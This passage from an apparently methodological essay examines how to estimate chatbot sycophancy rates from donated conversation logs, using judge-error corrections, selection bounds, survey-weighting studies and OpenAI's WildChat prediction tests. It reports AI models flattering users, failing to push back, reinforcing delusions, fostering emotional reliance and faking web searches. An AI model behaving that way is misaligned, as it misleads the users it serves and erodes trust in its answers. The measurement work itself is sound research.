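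Correcting each group with its own error rates recovers the sample's true rates of 40% and 12.8%. Weighting these by the population shares then gives 16.1%, the same as with perfect labels.

A researcher who weighted first would get a measured rate of 15.1%. The judge's specificity across the whole donated sample is 0.947, and correcting with that figure gives 13.2%. This is too low because relationship conversations, which produce most of the false positives, make up half of the sample but only 12% of the population. If the judge were equally accurate on every topic, the order would not matter. (Putting conversations under the wrong topic is a separate error, which this correction does not fix.)

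### One interval for label error and selection

A single interval can account for both label error and selection. The researcher first corrects the labels and then applies the selection limit γ, because the judge mislabelled responses after users had chosen which conversations to donate.

Suppose the judge in the running example has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.95 on both topics. It flags 175 of the 500 relationship conversations (35%) and 73 of the other 500 (14.6%). The researcher concludes only that sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90 and specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97, based on human labels for a random sample of the donated conversations.

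The corrected rates are lowest when sensitivity is at its highest and specificity is at its lowest. The rate for relationships is then (0.35 − 0.07) / (0.90 − 0.07), or 33.7%, and the rate for other guidance is 9.2%. With the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity, the rates are 47.8% and 17.3%.

Next, the researcher allows sycophantic conversations to be between half and twice as likely to enter the sample as other conversations on the same topic. This lowers the lower bounds for the two topics to 20.3% and 4.8% and raises the upper bounds to 64.6% and 29.5%. Weighting the topics by their population shares of 12% and 88% gives the overall range.

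| What the estimate allows for | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shares only, with the judge's labels taken as correct | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Label error, with known sensitivity and specificity | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Label error, with sensitivity and specificity known only within ranges | 12.1% | 21.0% |
| The same, with selection ratios up to 2 within topics | 6.7% | 33.7% |
| The same, with 95% sampling error | 4.8% | 39.7% |

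The range includes the true rate of 9% only after the researcher allows for selection. With perfect labels, the final interval would have been 7.5% to 30.9%, so uncertainty about the judge makes the interval about 50% wider.

The last row assumes that the conversations are independent and that the ranges for sensitivity and specificity contain the true values. If specificity could be as low as 0.85, the 14.6% of conversations about other guidance that the judge flagged could all be false positives, so the lower bound on the rate for that group would be zero.

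### How well judges measure sycophancy

Sensitivity and specificity require a true label, but people often disagree about what is sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two trained students and GPT-4o sorted replies into four groups: explicit endorsement of the user's action, implicit endorsement, non-endorsement and neutral. The students agreed on only 49% of replies, with a kappa of 0.31. When only explicit endorsement and non-endorsement were compared, they agreed on 84%, with a kappa of 0.67. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.70 with one student and 0.86 with the other, so its apparent accuracy depends on which student is assumed to be right.

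Even the better of these results might not be good enough for estimating prevalence. If the two labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.86 means agreement on 93% of replies. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.93 would measure a true rate of 2.3% as 9%. The students' sample had equal numbers of replies with each GPT-4o label, so these kappas are not enough to calculate the judge's error rates in ordinary traffic.

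*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to rate 838 conversations in which the researchers had told the chatbot either to flatter users or to challenge them. All three models scored the chatbots told to flatter higher, by an average of 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for human raters in one of the earlier studies.

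These figures measure how well the judges separate two extremes. If scores in each group followed a normal curve with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the groups would misclassify only about 1% of conversations. Ordinary conversations are likely to include many milder cases, which the judges could misclassify much more often.

The study gives no figure for how closely the judges agreed with people, or with one another, on individual conversations. Each judge rated each conversation once, and Rehani and colleagues leave open whether the ratings are stable and whether different models agree. At one point, their discussion names three models that differ from those in their methods section.

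*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that a language model's ratings correlated strongly with those of human research assistants. But ratings that were all one point too high would correlate just as strongly. To estimate prevalence, researchers also need to know how often the model labels frank conversations as sycophantic and sycophantic ones as frank.

### Rates under different definitions

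Correcting a judge's errors makes its rate match the definition that the human labellers used. It doesn't make rates under different definitions comparable.

Cheng and colleagues' action endorsement rate is the number of replies that explicitly endorse what the user did, divided by the number that explicitly endorse or explicitly do not endorse it. It leaves out implicit and neutral replies, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' answers to requests for advice. By this measure, Mistral-7B endorsed users' actions 77% of the time and people 39%. But explicit endorsements made up 11% of all Mistral-7B's replies and 12% of people's, so the choice of denominator changes which looks more sycophantic.

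Anthropic's grader instead checked for unwillingness to push back and for praise out of proportion to merit. Suppose that, of 100 replies to requests for advice, 30 explicitly endorse the user's plan, 5 oppose it and 65 are neutral. The action endorsement rate excludes neutral replies, so it is 30/35, or 86%. If eight of the endorsements and four of the neutral replies let a bad plan go unchallenged, the rate of failing to push back is 12% of all replies. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so their average of 49% is meaningless.

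Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure counts arguments. Their standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Converting that figure into a share of conversations requires a rule for how one-sided a conversation must be to count as sycophantic.

Researchers could convert between two definitions by applying both to the same conversations. If 90% of the conversations that were sycophantic under the first definition were also sycophantic under the second, along with 20% of the rest, the Rogan–Gladen formula could convert a rate under the second definition into a rate under the first, with 90% as the sensitivity and 20% as 1 − specificity. The conversion would hold for another collection only if those percentages were the same there, which would be doubtful if one collection consisted mostly of advice and the other of fiction.

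## Tests of how much adjustment recovers

Matching topic shares removed about 60% of the error in the running example, but the example's numbers are invented. To measure how much error adjustment removes in practice, researchers need cases with a known true rate. Survey statisticians have several such cases because governments run better surveys on some of the same questions or keep their own counts. For chatbots, only the companies can supply the true rate, and OpenAI has published one comparison.

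### Opt-in surveys checked against federal surveys

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested weighting on online surveys whose respondents had volunteered. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran three of these surveys in June and July 2016, each with more than 10,000 people from a different supplier. The questionnaire included 24 questions that also appear in high-quality federal surveys, on subjects such as voting, smoking and income.

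Before weighting, the volunteers' answers differed from the federal figures by 8.4 percentage points on average. The difference was less than 4 points for half of the questions, but the answers overstated turnout in the 2014 midterm elections by 32 points.

Mercer and colleagues corrected the samples with raking, classifier-based weights, matching and combinations of these methods. Matching pairs each member of a representative sample with the most similar volunteer and discards the volunteers left over. The researchers ran each method once with basic demographics, such as age and education, and once with four political variables added: party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

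| Adjustment | Average error | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points | 8% |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 points | 25% |
| Best method, with both sets of variables | 6.0 points | 29% |

Even the best method removed less than a third of the error. The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method, since no method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Larger samples hardly reduced the average error. With raking on both sets of variables, going from 2,000 people to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3 points.

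The demographic variables may be more useful than the 8% suggests. The suppliers had filled quotas to make the three samples demographically similar, which may have removed some of the error before weighting began.

Weighting worked best for questions about political engagement, where it cut the average error from 22.3 points to 10.6. Registered voters were overrepresented by 19 points, so reducing their weight also lowered the share who reported voting. Reported turnout in 2014 was still 17 points too high after weighting. Some respondents may have claimed to vote when they hadn't. Weighting can't remove that kind of error, just as it can't remove the false positives of a judge that labels conversations as sycophantic.

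For questions about personal finances, weighting made the estimates worse. The volunteers were poorer than the public but better educated. Giving highly educated people less weight also reduced the weight of people with higher incomes, which made the sample look even poorer. Matching on topic similarly made the estimate worse in the variant of the running example where embarrassed users held back sycophantic conversations.

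If adjustment removed only 30% of the error in the running example, the estimate would be 21.2% instead of 16.1%. The true rate is 9%.

### Vaccine surveys checked against official counts

The COVID-19 pandemic provided another test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted vaccinations while surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the weighted results of three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

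| Survey | Typical number of responses | Main weighting variables | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, urban or rural area, party | 4.2 points |

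The largest survey was the least accurate. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its effective sample size in April 2021 was fewer than 10 people. They used Meng's version of the measure, which counts selection bias as well as chance error. For a rate near 50%, the variance is 0.25, so an error of 17 points gives an effective sample size of 0.25/0.17², or about nine people.

Weighting on more variables doesn't explain most of the difference in accuracy. Household Pulse matched the population on education and race but still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and living in a rural area affected both vaccination and willingness to respond, and Household Pulse adjusted for neither.

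Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, to imitate the Facebook survey's weights. Its error rose by 1 point, to about 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points in the same period. Axios-Ipsos recruited people by post from a random sample of addresses and gave internet access to those who had none, so most of its advantage probably came from recruitment. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure.

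The errors were even larger in India. According to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average between May and September 2021. A smaller survey, with a median of 2,700 responses, overestimated it by 14 points.

### Trends and rankings in the vaccine surveys

A biased sample can get changes over time wrong, though researchers sometimes hope it won't. In the American surveys, the errors grew from a few points in January 2021 to as much as 17 points in May, so the two largest surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues point out that this can happen even if people's willingness to respond never changes.

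A constant selection ratio can produce much the same pattern. If vaccinated people were always twice as likely to respond, a true vaccination rate of 5% would appear as 9.5%, and one of 50% would appear as 66.7%. The error would grow from 4.5 points to 16.7, and the measured rise would be 57 points instead of 45. But the odds would rise by a factor of 19 in both the sample and the population. Odds are therefore a better guide to trends than percentage points when sharing habits are stable.

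Rankings were also unreliable, at least at first. In March 2021, the rank correlation between the Facebook survey's ordering of US states and the CDC's was 0.31 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Ignoring ties, the survey put about two in three pairs of states in the same order as the CDC, compared with the half expected from guessing. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, or nearly nine in ten pairs. If selection can distort a ranking of states within one survey, it can also distort a ranking of chatbots whose users have different sharing habits.

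### From surveys to chat logs

The surveys show that an adjustment's success on one question is a poor guide to its success on another. Adjusting for the same political variables halved the error on voting but increased the error on personal finances. Weights that reproduce the known share of conversations about work might therefore still give the wrong sycophancy rate.

Weighting might remove more of the error in chat logs than the 30% that Mercer and colleagues found, because researchers can match on what was said as well as who said it. Anthropic's sycophancy rate for personal guidance was 9% overall but as high as 38% depending on the subject, so a sample with the wrong mix of subjects could have a large error that weighting would correct.

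Weighting might also remove less bias from shared conversations than from surveys. People usually decide whether to take a survey before they see the questions, whereas people who share a conversation have already read the chatbot's replies. They can choose a conversation because it is flattering, and matching on topic would not correct for that.

The size of the survey errors in percentage points doesn't carry over either. With a selection ratio of 2, the error is nearly 17 points at a true rate of 50% and 7.5 points at 9%, although the 7.5-point error is larger relative to the true rate.

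### WildChat checked against ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has tested whether public conversations can predict how its models behave in ordinary use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each. OpenAI used the same procedure for its GPT-5.5 system card, but with recent private conversations.

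One of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, then judged all the new replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including hateful content and invented facts. Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

Of the predictions, 95% were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, but part of that correlation arises because some behaviours were thousands of times as common as others. A researcher interested in one behaviour would care more about whether WildChat ranks the models correctly on it. Across 18 of the categories, the rank correlation averaged 0.57.

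In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper on the same project, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues show how much accuracy is lost by using public data. They made predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from the public WildChat dataset and from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

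Even predictions from OpenAI's own conversations were imperfect, so some of the error has nothing to do with WildChat's users. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Their worst prediction was for how often the model would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

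Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for behaviours related to tool use and longer tasks. For these six categories, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that gap, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. Sycophancy in personal advice is more like the ordinary conversational categories, where the predictions were more accurate.

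Outsiders would also have less information than OpenAI's judge, which had access to the models' private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviours, such as concealing uncertainty, rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase in error might be smaller for sycophancy, which usually shows in the reply itself.

### What the WildChat test leaves out

The real rates in this test came from the same kind of automatic judge as the predictions. The test therefore shows how well WildChat predicts the judge's labels on ChatGPT traffic, which may differ from what people would conclude from reading the conversations. If the judge labels sympathy as flattery in both sets, both rates can be wrong even when they agree.

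Williams and colleagues filtered ChatGPT's traffic, leaving out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They also warn that WildChat might predict OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its conversations were originally with OpenAI's models.

The result might not hold for the larger WildChat-4.8M. Sheahan and Carroll used the first release, which ends in spring 2024, before most of the automated prompts mentioned earlier appeared. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, these prompts include requests to translate text or to pick out names in a text, which offer little opportunity for sycophancy and would lower its measured rate.

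Sycophancy was not one of the 19 categories. The closest were mental health, which covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The predictions for GPT-5.4 were too low for both, even with OpenAI's own recent conversations.

| Behaviour | Predicted, per 100,000 replies | Measured after release | Error factor |
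|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |

These behaviours also seem far rarer than sycophancy. The most common one Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, presenting invented facts as true, occurred in 0.32% of replies. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations, although that rate is per conversation rather than per reply.

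Neither the post nor the paper reports reweighting WildChat to resemble current ChatGPT use. The factor of 2.44 is therefore the error without any correction for the mix of conversations, and reweighting might reduce it. The gaps described earlier between Australian WildChat conversations and ChatGPT use worldwide suggest that the mix needs substantial correction. OpenAI could repeat its test with weights based on its published usage shares and report how much the error fell.

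### A threefold error at a rate of 9%

Sheahan and Carroll say that predictions from WildChat are within roughly a factor of three on average. That is precise enough to show that a behaviour occurring in 0.01% of replies is rare, but it is much less useful for sycophancy. If the estimate is 9%, a threefold error in either direction would put the true rate at 3% or 27%.

The range depends on whether the factor applies to the rate or to the odds. For rare behaviours the two are almost the same, so OpenAI's test can't show which is more appropriate for a rate of 9%.

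| Error factor | Where the factor comes from | True rate if it applies to the rate | True rate if it applies to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | Average with OpenAI's recent conversations | 5.1% to 15.8% | 5.3% to 14.8% |
| 2.44 | Average with WildChat, in the paper | 3.7% to 22.0% | 3.9% to 19.4% |
| 3 | Rough average with WildChat, in the post | 3.0% to 27.0% | 3.2% to 22.9% |
| 11 | Limit for 95% of WildChat predictions | 0.8% to 99% | 0.9% to 52% |

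The first three rows use average errors, so some predictions would be further off than these rows show. The range in the last row covers nearly all of the predictions but is almost as wide as the worst-case bounds.

In the running example, the raw rate from the invented donations is 26.4%, or 2.9 times the true rate, so a threefold error is about as large as the error from leaving those donations unadjusted. Matching on topic lowers the estimate to 16.1%, which is 1.8 times the true rate.

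### New replies to donated conversations

In the OpenAI test, the new replies could not have influenced which conversations WildChat's visitors shared, because the visitors never saw them. Donated logs contain the original replies, which users read before deciding what to release, so those replies can influence the decision.

Outsiders could use the same method on donated conversations by discarding the final replies and having the chatbot write new ones. How much this would help depends on how far the user's message determines whether the reply is sycophantic. In the running example, the true rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations is 25%, and the rate among donated ones is 40%. Suppose each conversation consists of one message and one reply, and a new reply is as likely to be sycophantic as the original was before anyone read it.

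| How the chance of sycophancy varies between messages | Rate with the donated replies | Rate with new replies |
|---|---|---|
| Every message has a 25% chance | 40% | 25% |
| Half have a 40% chance and half have a 10% chance | 40% | 26.8% |
| A quarter always get a sycophantic reply and the rest never do | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, donors chose conversations in which the chatbot happened to be sycophantic, and writing new replies removes that selection completely. In the last row, donors who chose sycophantic replies also chose the messages that produce them, so new replies are just as sycophantic as the old ones. In the middle row, the riskier messages make up 1.4 / (1.4 + 1.1), or 56%, of the donated messages instead of half, which gives a rate of 0.56 × 40% + 0.44 × 10%, or 26.8%.

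Researchers could find out which row is closest to reality by generating several replies to each message. If some messages nearly always get sycophantic replies and others almost never do, new replies will not remove much of the bias. Researchers would still have to correct the mix of topics, because new replies don't change which messages people donated, and too many of those may be about relationships.

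Longer conversations are harder to test by replacing only the last reply, because the earlier replies stay in the transcript and a chatbot that has already flattered someone may continue to do so. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, so their test provides less evidence about long conversations.

The method also gives a rate for final replies, while the prevalence in this example is a rate for conversations. That rate applies to the model that writes the new replies, which may not be the one the donors used. If the company has withdrawn the original model, researchers can't recreate its replies.

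### Differences that remain after matching

Adjusting for topic or length works only if the remaining differences between a sample and its target population are unrelated to sycophancy. In Suh and Chang's matching experiment, the matched subsets of public collections had the same size, the same average length, and the same totals under every label for task, subject and type of follow-up. A classifier could still tell the collections apart more accurately than guessing, which would have been right half the time.

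| Collections | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

The classifier could not use the chatbots' writing styles, because Suh and Chang had hidden the replies and removed telltale marks such as placeholders for names. It also wasn't mainly using length. In a test with three collections, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, a classifier given only the number of turns and words was right 39% of the time, compared with 69% for one given only the user's first message.

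More detailed matching on the same labels might remove some of the remaining difference. The researchers matched each set of categories separately, as raking does, rather than in combination. Two subsets could therefore contain equal numbers of requests for advice and equal numbers of conversations about health, while only one contained many requests for health advice. That difference could affect how often the chatbot's responses are sycophantic.

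But a difference that a classifier can detect may not affect the sycophancy rate. Suppose 80% of the conversations in one collection begin with "please", compared with 20% in another. A classifier that looks only for that word will identify the source 80% of the time, whether or not politeness is related to sycophancy. If chatbots are equally sycophantic to polite and blunt users, the two collections will have the same sycophancy rate. If the rate is 15% for polite users and 5% for blunt ones, the collections will have rates of 13% and 7%.

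Another experiment by Suh and Chang shows that how users write can affect what a chatbot does. They trained a separate model on each collection to imitate its users, then had these simulated users ask the same chatbot for help with the same 100 maths problems. The chatbot solved 9.6% of the problems with simulated WildChat users and 26.8% with simulated ShareChat users. Matching on topic could not have removed this gap, because the problems were identical.

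That experiment measured success at maths, and simulated users may exaggerate the habits of real ones. To test sycophancy directly, researchers could have the same chatbot reply to users' messages from two matched subsets and compare how often it was sycophantic. If the rates differed by more than chance would explain, the messages would differ in some way that affects sycophancy but isn't captured by the labels.

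Suh and Chang also tried the reverse, matching two collections on the classifier's scores without using the category labels. This also removed most of the differences in category. Between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, the gap in what users wanted done fell from 13.1 points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 points expected from chance. Weights from a classifier that uses the text of the messages might correct for more than weights based on topic and length. But they would make estimates less precise, and nobody has shown that they bring an estimated sycophancy rate closer to the true rate.

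### The missing test for chat logs

No published study appears to have reweighted chat logs and then checked the resulting rate of a chatbot's behaviour against a known value. The survey studies tested weighting only on people's answers. OpenAI had the true rates for its chatbot but reported no reweighting. Suh and Chang matched conversations without a true rate to check the result against.

Anthropic could run the missing test with the random sample and the feedback conversations it already holds. It could have one judge label conversations from the same period in both sets, then weight the feedback conversations by topic, then length, then pushback, and report how much closer each step brings the estimate to the random sample's rate.

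Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test with a variable whose true share is known. They have to leave it out of the weights, because the weighted sample would otherwise match it automatically. Suppose 16% of a company's guidance conversations contain pushback, compared with 36% of a donated sample, and weighting by topic lowers the sample's figure to 30%. Weighting has then removed 6 of the 20 points of error. Such a small improvement would suggest that topic misses something important about who donates. Removing most of the error would be weaker evidence in favor of the weights, since they could still fail on sycophancy, as the Pew study's did on personal finances.

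The table compares the error left in the tests that researchers have carried out.

| Test | Truth available | Adjustment made | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer and colleagues, all 24 questions | Federal surveys | Best weighting on demographics and politics | 6.0 points, down from 8.4 |
| Mercer and colleagues, political engagement | Federal surveys | Weighting on demographics and politics | 10.6 points, down from 22.3 |
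| Bradley and colleagues, Delphi-Facebook | CDC vaccination counts | The survey's own weights | 17 points |
| Bradley and colleagues, Household Pulse | CDC vaccination counts | The survey's own weights, including education and race | 14 points |
| Bradley and colleagues, Axios-Ipsos | CDC vaccination counts | Random recruitment by post, then weighting | 4.2 points |
| Williams and colleagues, WildChat | Judge's labels on filtered ChatGPT traffic | New final replies, no reported reweighting | Average factor of 2.44 |
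| Williams and colleagues, recent ChatGPT conversations | Judge's labels on filtered ChatGPT traffic | New final replies | Average factor of 1.75 |
| Suh and Chang | Source of each conversation, but no behaviour rate | Matching on task, subject, follow-up type and length | Unknown for sycophancy; a classifier still identified 74.9% to 83.2% of sources |
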